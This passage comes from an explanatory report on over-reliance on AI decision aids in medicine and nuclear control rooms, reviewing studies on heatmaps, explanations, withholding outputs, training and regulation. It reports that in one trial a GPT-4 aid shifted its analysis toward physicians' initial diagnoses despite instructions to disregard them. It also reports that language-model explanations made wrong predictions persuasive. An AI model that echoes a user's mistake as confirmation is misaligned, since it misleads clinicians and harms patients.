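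The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right, because the Polish doctors switched between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once the aid is gone. Such fading would fit a change in habits of attention better than a loss of skill, and doctors with an average of 27 years' experience seem unlikely to forget how to recognise a polyp in three months.

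The studies also counted different things. The Norwegian measure left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would not show a decline limited to those. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, did not change, but there were too few of them to rule out a large fall. If doctors are mainly missing small polyps, the harm to patients would be less than the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% suggests.

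The Polish arrangement is probably more relevant to hospitals. Few hospitals will permanently remove a useful aid, but software fails, and doctors may work at one site that has it and another that does not. Reactor operators, by contrast, rarely diagnose a serious fault outside a simulator, so whether they keep the skill will depend mostly on how often they train without the aid.

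## Safeguards that have been tested

Researchers have tried four main ways to reduce over-reliance: explaining the machine's output, asking people to form a view before seeing it, hiding outputs that are probably wrong, and letting trainees experience the machine's failures. Several of these safeguards reduced one kind of error but not another. Licensed reactor crews took part only in studies of how much a display should show about automation. The evidence on the other safeguards comes from clinicians, students and members of the public.

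### Heatmaps on mammograms

A heatmap can show that a program relied on an irrelevant part of an image. But if the program found a real lump and misclassified it, the heatmap may look the same as it would for a correct classification.

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) tested heatmaps with six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the experiment. The radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, with at least a month between rounds. They worked alone in the first round, saw an AI program's suggested category in the second, and saw the suggestion with a heatmap in the third. The researchers shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category on the BI-RADS scale without telling the radiologists.

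For some of these mammograms, the radiologists saw the computer's wrong suggestion before deciding. For others, they gave their own reading before seeing the suggestion, and the researchers counted how often they then changed a correct reading to match it.

| When the wrong suggestion appeared | Errors with the suggestion alone | Errors with a heatmap as well |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist decided | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
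| After a first reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The two least experienced radiologists improved most with heatmaps. When the computer's suggestion came first, they followed 41.7% of wrong suggestions without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. The two most experienced radiologists followed 30.0% without heatmaps and about one in six with them. Each pair made only 60 of these decisions, so the results are a poor guide to junior or senior radiologists in general.

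The radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last round, after they had read every mammogram twice. By then they may have become surer of their own opinions or warier of the program. The raw counts show the error rate falling from 36.1% to 17.8%, but the researchers' statistical model gives a smaller benefit. Its adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 would lower the rate to about 24%.

The way the researchers created the errors may also have favoured the heatmaps. They altered the suggested category, but if they left the heatmap unchanged, it would still have fitted the original rating, and a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch. When a program makes a mistake of its own, the heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation as the suggestion. This might be one reason heatmaps helped so little in the earlier study of respiratory failure, where the models themselves were biased.

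### Explanations in plain language

A language model can explain a diagnosis in sentences, which most people find easier to follow than a heatmap. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of explanation. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

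In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI program gave the right answer for ten of the photographs and the wrong answer for two. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one kind of explanation. The table shows how far accuracy changed, in percentage points, when people had the AI's help:

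| Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (prediction and confidence level only) | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. People seem to have followed the advice more often without getting better at judging it. The written explanations still produced the largest overall gain (7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone), but only because the AI was right five times out of six.

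The language model was used to explain whatever the AI had predicted. In one case, the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the language model's explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Such asymmetry is a real sign of melanoma, so someone without medical training had little chance of spotting the error. When the AI was right, people also trusted written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

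In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions. The AI's explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues attribute this to AI systems explaining bad recommendations as persuasively as good ones.

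In Xu and colleagues' second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph, with up to three guesses. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The physicians' accuracy rose most with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least with written explanations (17.7 points), though this difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, whatever the explanation. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes this as clinicians catching the AI's errors.

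However, the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall, because without AI their first guess was right only 11.5% of the time. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI would have scored the same. The experiment therefore shows that bad advice led physicians to lose few correct answers, but not that they recognised the advice as bad.

Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students to check whether expertise had protected the physicians. They called participants "deferential" if they never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong, and found more of them among the students. But this measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still have a 78% chance of getting two photographs wrong when the AI was also wrong on both. The measure also exaggerates the study's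 finding that people who defer to AI tend to be worse at the task already.

The physicians' confidence did match their accuracy better with written explanations than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.08). This can help doctors recognize when to ask a colleague, but the experiment didn't give them that option.

### Showing reactor crews what the automation is doing

In a control room, transparency usually means showing operators what the automation is doing and why. In some other engineering fields it means almost the opposite, that a technology works so smoothly its users don't notice it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call the first "seeing into" a system and the second "seeing through" it. They illustrate the danger of the second with the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, because the designers had intended one of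 the aircraft's automatic flight-control functions to be invisible to pilots.

In the earlier example of a controller that hides a leak by pumping more water into a tank, an ordinary display might show only the steady water level. A transparent one would also show the rising flow and the pump's limit.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. In the first two, crews performed better with displays that made the automation of individual components more visible, including controllers, protection functions and interlocks (devices that block an unsafe action). In the third, automation carried out the steps of a procedure and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the researchers did not find the same benefit.

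One possible reason is that an operator who sees a controller pumping harder learns something about the plant, while one who sees that the computer has reached step seven still has to decide whether that step is right. The separate displays may also have been a problem, because they gave operators another place to look. We can't tell these explanations apart using the experiments, since the third used both a different type of automation and a different kind of display.

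Evidence from outside the nuclear industry is also mixed. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of the leading design model for transparency, which American military researchers developed for computer agents. The model predicts that more information will improve performance, but it did so only sometimes. Effects on situation awareness were small or absent, and most effects on workload were weak. Teams also interpreted the model differently when they built their displays, so their results are hard to combine.

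The three nuclear experiments support showing operators what a pump controller or protection system is doing. None of them tested a diagnostic aid, so it is still unknown whether seeing how an aid reached its diagnosis would help a crew reject a wrong one.

### Seeing the advice first or second

People who have to answer before they see the computer's advice will probably search more thoroughly, but they may still change their answer to match the computer's. The extra step also takes time, so Lee advised against it for urgent decisions in control rooms.

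Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 American physicians. Each had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, using ordinary resources such as search engines and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answer into the program. The AI listed points of agreement and disagreement, and the physicians could revise their answers.

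Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored an average of 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the analysis. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the second group's improvement may have come from taking another look at the case.

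The trial did not deliberately include wrong advice, and the AI alone averaged 87%, so following it closely was usually a good strategy. That could explain why the physicians who saw its analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the most practical part of the score. If they were relying on the AI more, that reliance would lower their scores whenever it was wrong.

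In the second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose after the physicians saw the AI's analysis in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of those 12 fell by only one point out of four. Everett and colleagues interpret the falls as a sign that AI recommendations can interfere with performance, though physicians can also change a right answer to a wrong one without seeing any AI advice.

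Asking the physician first created a different problem. The AI was given the physician's answer along with the case, and its analysis shifted towards that answer even though the researchers had told it to disregard it. In a sample of 29 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in a matched sample where the AI had worked independently. A physician with the wrong diagnosis might therefore take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it was only repeating her mistake. Running the AI on the case notes before giving it the physician's answer should prevent this.

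Two of the experiments described above compared giving wrong advice before and after people made their own judgement, and neither found a large difference. In Pesapane's study, radiologists made the error in 36.1% of cases when the suggestion came first and 33.9% when it came second. The second figure probably understates how often they abandoned a correct reading, because the 180 cases seem to include some the radiologists had already misread. If about 86% of their first readings were correct, as on the unaltered cases, they abandoned roughly 39% of their correct readings.

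Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see the AI's prediction before or after giving an answer. Final accuracy was about the same either way, for both the public and physicians. Somewhat more people counted as deferential when the prediction came first, but among the public this difference was not significant, and the measure has the flaw described earlier. Participants who saw the prediction first also had some protection, because they could reconsider after it left the screen. Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's prediction.

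That advice is sensible for image reading, where the main worry is that people will skip places the software leaves unmarked. But none of these experiments tested it with an aid that failed to flag a problem. In the 2004 mammography experiment, readers with the software did worse on unmarked cancers even though they had been told to examine the films first.

### Withholding doubtful outputs

A program that estimates when its output is likely to be wrong could withhold that output and leave the decision to the user. Computer scientists call this selective prediction. They usually evaluate it by calculation, assuming that people will decide as they would without a computer. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 American hospital clinicians.

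Each clinician treated nine patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have more than one cause at once. For each patient, they decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. They had no AI help with the first three patients. For the other six, an AI model rated how likely each condition was. The researchers showed all the model's predictions to 125 clinicians. For the other 134, they hid the wrong ones behind the message "the model defers to you". They also hid a few correct ones, about 11% of those hidden, because no real system would pick out its mistakes perfectly.

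The table covers only the conditions for which the second group saw this message:

| | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients with the condition who went untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients without the condition who received treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |

(The three rows come from separate statistical models, so the figures do not combine exactly.)

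Seeing the AI's wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 points, and withholding those predictions recovered about five of those points. Unnecessary treatment returned to its normal level, but missed treatment stayed as common as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. With the predictions withheld, clinicians missed about 11 more of every 100 conditions that needed treatment than they did with no AI at all. According to Jabbour and colleagues, missing treatment may be the more harmful mistake in respiratory failure.

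The researchers suggest that clinicians took a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent. For example, if the model rates heart failure as likely but withholds its prediction for pneumonia, a doctor may feel that heart failure explains the patient's breathlessness and stop looking. The predictions on the screen also come to mind more easily than the missing one. Before starting, clinicians had to tick a box to confirm that a model withholding a prediction "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but they may not have kept this in mind.

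The results only partly support that explanation. If clinicians treated a withheld prediction as a "no", they should have given fewer treatments of every kind, including unnecessary ones. But unnecessary treatment was no less common than without AI (41% versus 40%). The margins of error are too wide to rule out a fall, but clinicians may also have judged these conditions less well when they saw only part of the model's output. They did rate the cases as harder when predictions were missing.

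Clinicians who had used decision support before seemed to cope better when the model withheld a prediction. Their rate of missed treatment rose by only 2 points, compared with 13 points for those new to such tools. Experience may have taught them what a missing output means, but they were also more likely to be older and to be physicians. The researchers did not test whether the difference in missed treatment was statistically significant.

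A real system would probably do worse than the one in the experiment. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction. A working program would have to use its own confidence estimates to decide which predictions to hide, so it would still show wrong predictions rated as high-confidence.

Results were more encouraging in an earlier wildlife conservation test, where Bondi and colleagues (2022) found that withholding AI output reduced the harm from wrong predictions. According to Jabbour and colleagues, participants in that test saw either the AI's whole output or none of it, so no partial list could mislead them. An operator support system that hid one doubtful fault and displayed three others would be closer to the hospital experiment. Nobody seems to have tested this with reactor crews.

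### Training with planted failures

Telling people that a machine can fail has little effect if they have only seen it succeed. Bahner and colleagues tested whether experiencing failures works better, using the spacecraft life-support simulation described earlier. They analysed results from 23 of the 24 engineering students who took part. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid then missed two of the ten faults for about half the students and caught every fault for the others.

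In the test that followed, the aid detected nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The trained students had also been watching the system more closely while no alarm was sounding, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with about 14 for the others.

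The advantage of practising with misses lasted only until the warned students had seen a miss themselves. When the aid missed a second fault three faults later, 22% of the warned students failed to notice it, about the same as the 18% among those who had practised with misses. The warned students had apparently learned the same lesson from one real failure. In a plant or hospital, though, the first failure may cause harm, so it is better to learn from one in a simulator.

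Practice with missed alarms did not help students reject a wrong diagnosis that the aid gave at the end of the test. Overall, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Those who rejected it had been opening 89% of the readings needed to check earlier diagnoses, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. Most of the students who accepted it had therefore got into the habit of checking incompletely well before the aid went wrong.

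Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely between alarms. The students seem to have judged the alarms and the diagnoses separately, even though one program produced both. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of each function that people will rely on. For an operator support system, that would mean practising with faults that trigger no alarm and with faults that the system misdiagnoses.

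Training of this kind could make people distrust a good aid, and extra checking takes attention from other work. The experiment did not measure either effect. It also tested students within hours of their training, so it does not show how often a crew or a radiology department would need to repeat the training.

### Matching safeguards to errors

A safeguard against commission errors may do nothing for omission errors, so the choice depends on how the aid is likely to fail. The table leaves out accountability, which reduced both kinds of error among students but not clearly among pilots:

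| Safeguard | Error it reduced in tests | What it left or made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | Commission errors, among six radiologists | Radiologists still followed about one wrong suggestion in six; heatmaps helped little with biased models |
| Explanations written by a language model | None clearly | More commission errors among people without medical training |
| Displays of what component automation is doing | No specific error measured; licensed reactor crews performed better overall | No similar benefit when automation carried out procedures |
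| Own answer before the advice | None clearly | Radiologists still abandoned correct readings; a language model may repeat the user's mistake |
| Withholding doubtful outputs | Commission errors that lead to unnecessary treatment | Clinicians missed more conditions than they did without AI |
| Practice with missed alarms | Omission errors, at the first missed alarm | No fewer commission errors |
| Practice with wrong diagnoses | Incomplete checking, a cause of commission errors | No closer watch while the aid was silent |

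## Whether an imperfect aid helps on balance

A decision aid can mislead people in some cases and still reduce their errors overall if it is right often enough. How often it has to be right depends on how much people gain from correct advice and lose from incorrect advice. No safeguard tested so far prevents every error an aid causes, so a hospital or plant has to weigh the remaining errors against the aid's benefits.

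### The break-even point

Let q be the share of the aid's outputs that are good. G is the average gain in accuracy when an output is good, and L is the average loss when it is bad, both compared with people working without the aid. The aid improves average accuracy if

q × G > (1 − q) × L

which is the same as

q > L / (G + L)

In Jabbour and colleagues' study of respiratory failure, an accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and biased models lowered it by 11.3. At these rates, an aid would raise average accuracy only if more than about 80% of its outputs were good (11.3 / (2.9 + 11.3)). Average accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points if 90% of outputs were good and fall by about 1.4 if only 70% were.

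The break-even point depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. Gains and losses were both more than four times as large in Skitka's flight task as in Jabbour's study, but their ratio was similar, so the break-even point was about the same.

80% is not a sound standard for buying an aid, because the biased models made systematic errors, and scattered errors might be easier or harder to catch. Systematic errors can also harm one group while the average improves. Suppose a model is wrong only for patients over 80, who make up a tenth of a hospital's patients. Average accuracy would rise by the 1.5 points calculated above, while accuracy for the oldest patients would fall by 11.3 points.

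The formula also treats the loss as fixed, although people may check a very reliable aid less and so lose more accuracy when it fails. This would not cancel out a better aid's benefit to average accuracy. Clinicians in Jabbour's study were right 73% of the time on their own, so a bad output could lower their accuracy by at most 73 points. Even with that loss, an aid with 99% good outputs would raise average accuracy by 2.1 points, more than the 1.5 points from an aid with 90%.

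### One severe miss

Suppose clinicians make 1,000 decisions with an aid that is right 95% of the time. At the rates in Jabbour's study, they would get about 28 more decisions right because of the aid's correct outputs and about six fewer because of its incorrect ones, a net gain of 22. This is a gain in average accuracy, which weights every decision equally, whatever its consequences.

Suppose that each of the 28 improved decisions spares a patient two days in hospital, or 56 days in total. Five of the six extra errors each keep a patient in hospital two days longer. The sixth is a missed case of heart failure, and the patient dies five years earlier as a result, a loss of about 1,800 days. The patients would be much worse off as a group, even though the clinicians made more correct decisions with the aid.

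If each decision made worse by a bad output does ten times as much harm as an improved decision does good, the break-even point rises from 80% to 97.5%. If it does 100 times as much harm, the break-even point rises to 99.7%.

An aid can also prevent a severe error. Njeri, a clinician, says she would have missed a heart defect in an infant in Nairobi without an AI tool that checks her work (Michigan Public, 2026). A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One such case could outweigh many small errors, but stories like this overrepresent an aid's successes, because a clinician who accepts false reassurance may never learn of the mistake.

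### Comparisons of clinicians with and without AI

On average, clinicians do better with AI than without it. In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu and colleagues analysed 52 studies in clinical settings and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician using AI rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. The Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports an average gain of seven percentage points over clinicians alone and says that fewer than half of the teams beat both.

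A doctor might diagnose 70% of cases correctly alone and 80% with an AI that scores 85% by itself. The aid has helped her, but she would have scored higher by accepting every answer it gave. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, a study of 250 physicians who wrote treatment plans. Their plans scored about 53 out of 100 without the system and 66 with it, but the system's own plans scored 19 points higher still. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the system. The score measured how well a plan met requirements set by specialists, not what happened to patients.

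The same pattern appears outside medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments from many fields and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the same studies, argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic because the experiments paid too little attention to human learning. People who discover when an aid is wrong may learn when to overrule it. This is a reasonable hope where feedback comes quickly, but radiologists seldom get quick feedback.

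Liu and colleagues also found larger gains when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgement first. As in Everett and colleagues' trial, the higher scores may only reflect closer agreement with an AI that was usually right, so they don't necessarily count against asking for an independent judgement first. The same may also be true of the larger gains among junior clinicians than senior ones, since inexperienced radiologists also did worst when the advice was wrong.

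Few studies measure the effects on patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covered 140 studies, of which 121 reported favourable results, but most measured short-term performance on a task. Of the 26 studies on treatment decisions and planning, only four measured clinical outcomes in patients.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest trial of an aid in routine use is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which enrolled more than 105,000 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. It randomly assigned women to screening with or without the aid, unlike the older comparisons of CAD in American clinics.

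*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compares breast cancer screening with and without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, a commercial program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to switch on the program's marks only at the end of their reading.

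Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The table combines results from both papers:

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
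|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Recalls of women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found more cancers with almost no increase in false alarms. The trial tested whether the interval-cancer rate was no more than 20% higher with AI than without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which met that standard. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

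The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it does not show how many of the extra cancers were dangerous. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards (about 82 with AI and 93 without it). Most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some may be dangerous cancers caught early, which is the purpose of screening, and others might never have harmed the woman. Both kinds raise sensitivity as the trial calculated it.

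Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which makes a real benefit plausible. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that the team will study the next screening round to see whether AI reduces advanced cancers. (Despite its headline, the article reports fewer interval cancers with AI.)

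### Why the trial differs from planted-error experiments

Experimenters who plant errors can observe how people respond to each one. In MASAI, radiologists encountered only the errors the program made during ordinary screening. Fewer than one in 100 of the women screened had cancer, compared with two thirds of the cases in the Nottingham eye-tracking study.

The program's score also determined how many people read each mammogram. The trial therefore compares two ways of organising screening and does not isolate how the marks or scores affect a reader's judgement. One radiologist with AI might miss some cancers she would have found alone and still match two radiologists without it.

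Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence readers, which they call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should be less likely to recall a woman with a low score and more likely to recall one with a high score. This makes sense on average because cancer is much rarer at low scores. But when the program gives a cancer a low score, the conditions are right for an omission error, because only one radiologist reads the mammogram and she has a reason to expect no cancer.

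The radiologists often overruled the program. Their instructions were to recall women in the highest-risk group, about 1% of the total, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of that group. Hernström and colleagues credit this willingness to reject the program's flags with keeping false alarms low, though it is little evidence of how carefully a radiologist searches a mammogram with a low score.

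The overall results do not separate cancers the program flagged from those it scored as low risk. Lång told Allegretto that her team is also running the program on the control group's mammograms. The researchers could then compare radiologists who saw a low score with radiologists who read similar mammograms without a score. If the radiologists who saw the score missed more cancers, that would be direct evidence of over-reliance in routine screening.

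The favourable results also come from one country's screening programme, one AI program and 16 radiologists, 14 of whom had more than five years' experience. A clinic with less experienced readers can't assume it would do as well.

### Primary care in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool that Njeri used. The trial took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma diagnose and treat most patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool, which used the language model GPT-4o to check their notes and automatically offer advice that they could ignore.

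*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), an earlier study at the same clinics, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In the new trial, experts reviewed 2,000 patient records, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI. Treatment plans improved by about as much. But the experts relied on the officers' notes, and the tool led officers to write fuller notes, which may have made some diagnoses look better justified.

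These improvements did not clearly benefit patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the result favoured AI, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment was necessary because the researchers had randomised officers, not patients, and the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients without AI and 90 with it. Neither result establishes a benefit or a harm. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

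Better diagnosis may have made little difference because about 98% of patients did well anyway. Outcomes also depend on what happens outside the clinic, and two weeks may be too short to see some benefits. The clinics already audited their care regularly, which left less room for improvement.

Officers also made limited use of the advice. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which the tool raised its most serious type of alert. They rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officers' decisions unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these must have involved advice the experts had rated safe, so under-reliance was probably a bigger problem than over-reliance. The 42 cases of poor advice are too few to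 estimate precisely how often officers would accept it.

### Rare failures and reactor accidents

A trial can show that an aid helps on average without showing how people behave when it fails. If an aid gives dangerous advice once in every 1,000 cases, a trial of 5,000 patients would include about five such cases. If clinicians followed the advice in three of them, the true rate at which clinicians follow dangerous advice could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Three injured patients would also barely change the average for 5,000.

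The Kenyan trial had this difficulty even when it counted serious harms from any cause. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the group without it died or went to hospital. The researchers judged that the tool had caused none of these events, but they warn that the similar numbers are not evidence of equal safety. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

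Trials also test one version of an aid for a limited time. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients for less than three months, which is too short to show whether officers would check less after years of good advice. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to perform better. If they do, users will see fewer errors but also get less practice catching them.

A trial of this kind is impossible for a reactor aid. Suppose a serious accident happens once in every 10,000 years of reactor operation, and a trial includes 400 reactors, roughly the number in the world. Half of them receive an aid that halves the risk of an accident. The researchers would wait about 33 years on average for the first accident in either group, and one accident could not show whether the aid worked.

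The medical results cannot show whether an imperfect aid would help in a reactor control room. In MASAI, AI often replaced the second radiologist, while a reactor aid would normally join a full crew that already has alarms, procedures and automatic protection. Radiologists also read thousands of mammograms a year, so small gains add up, whereas a crew may never face the accident the aid was designed for. Even if simulator experiments showed how often crews follow a wrong diagnosis, a plant would also need to know how often the aid misdiagnoses real faults and how much damage each mistake could do before the crew or the protection system intervened.

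## Requirements for introducing an aid

American nuclear plants use AI mainly for documents, defect reports and inspection data, so they have not yet had to settle most of these questions for AI in the control room. Medicine is much further ahead, with more than a thousand AI devices authorised for sale in the United States. Regulators in both sectors have rules relevant to over-reliance, but none of the main rules requires developers to measure how often users follow wrong advice.

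### Current use

In August 2026, the American company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, an AI assistant for the country's nuclear plants. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes models trained on public NRC documents and combined with the industry's operating records and equipment procedures. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, one tool uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, and a second covers operating experience. The industry piloted both for six months before the general release. Nuclear Engineering International names Constellation, which operates 21 reactors, among the early adopters.

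Neither tool controls a reactor or diagnoses faults in real time, but either could contribute to an omission error. For example, an engineer might ask which past failures resemble a new defect, and the search might leave out the most important one. Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting tool, which may be closer to an operator support system.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year. MedTech Dive puts the total since 1995 at more than 1,400, most of them in radiology. A vendor's guide, IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), counts 1,614 after the September update to the FDA's list. The FDA compiles its list mainly by searching authorisation documents for AI-related terms, and warns that it is not comprehensive. The list includes devices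 that companies may sell, whether or not hospitals use them, and leaves out advisory software that American law does not treat as a device.

### Nuclear human-factors review

NRC staff use a guide called NUREG-0711 to review the human-factors work behind a new control room or a major change to one. A companion guide, NUREG-0700, covers the design of screens and controls. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) summarises both. Under NUREG-0711, an applicant has to justify which tasks it automates, evaluate what operators will have to monitor, and show that operators can take over manually if the automation fails. Reviewers can use NUREG-0700 to judge how prominently a screen displays information, whether it keeps operators engaged, and how it presents uncertainty.

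The last major test is integrated system validation, in which crews work through scenarios in a simulator and evaluators decide whether the hardware, software and people together meet the performance requirements. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017) includes a paper on these tests by Pedro Trueba Alonso of Tecnatom, a Spanish engineering company. His observers know in advance what will go wrong. They log who did what and when, which information and procedures each person used, and what crew members told one another. He recommends that the tests include the human actions that matter most in the plant's risk assessment.

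Trueba Alonso also points out that validation comes at the end of the design process, when serious problems are expensive to fix, and that a few days in a simulator cannot cover everything in detail. Some plants validate only changes to safety systems. He thinks this could be too narrow, because other changes can also alter operators' tasks or worsen their performance. A diagnostic aid that only gives advice might fall outside the safety systems, so these plants could introduce one without a full validation.

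Showing that operators can take over from failed automation does not show that they will reject a wrong diagnosis on a working screen, because a blank display is easier to notice. Even if a validation includes a wrong diagnosis, testing a few crews is not enough to show that the aid is safe. If crews would follow a particular wrong diagnosis 20% of the time, and four crews each faced it once, there would be a 41% chance that none of them followed it (0.8⁴).

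### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Providers must also enable these people to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the act and set new dates. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the act lists by their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by existing product-safety law. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, puts critical infrastructure in the first group and medical devices in the second.

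Systems in the first group that are on the market by December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private operator could therefore install an aid in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying.

It is also unclear whether a reactor aid would count as high-risk. For critical infrastructure, the rules cover safety components, a term the July amendments narrowed. According to Orrick, it now excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience or efficiency, but still includes AI whose failure would endanger people's health. If an aid diagnoses leaks, a wrong diagnosis could send the crew to the wrong procedure. Its supplier would therefore have a weak argument that the aid merely assists a crew who can fall back on alarms and procedures.

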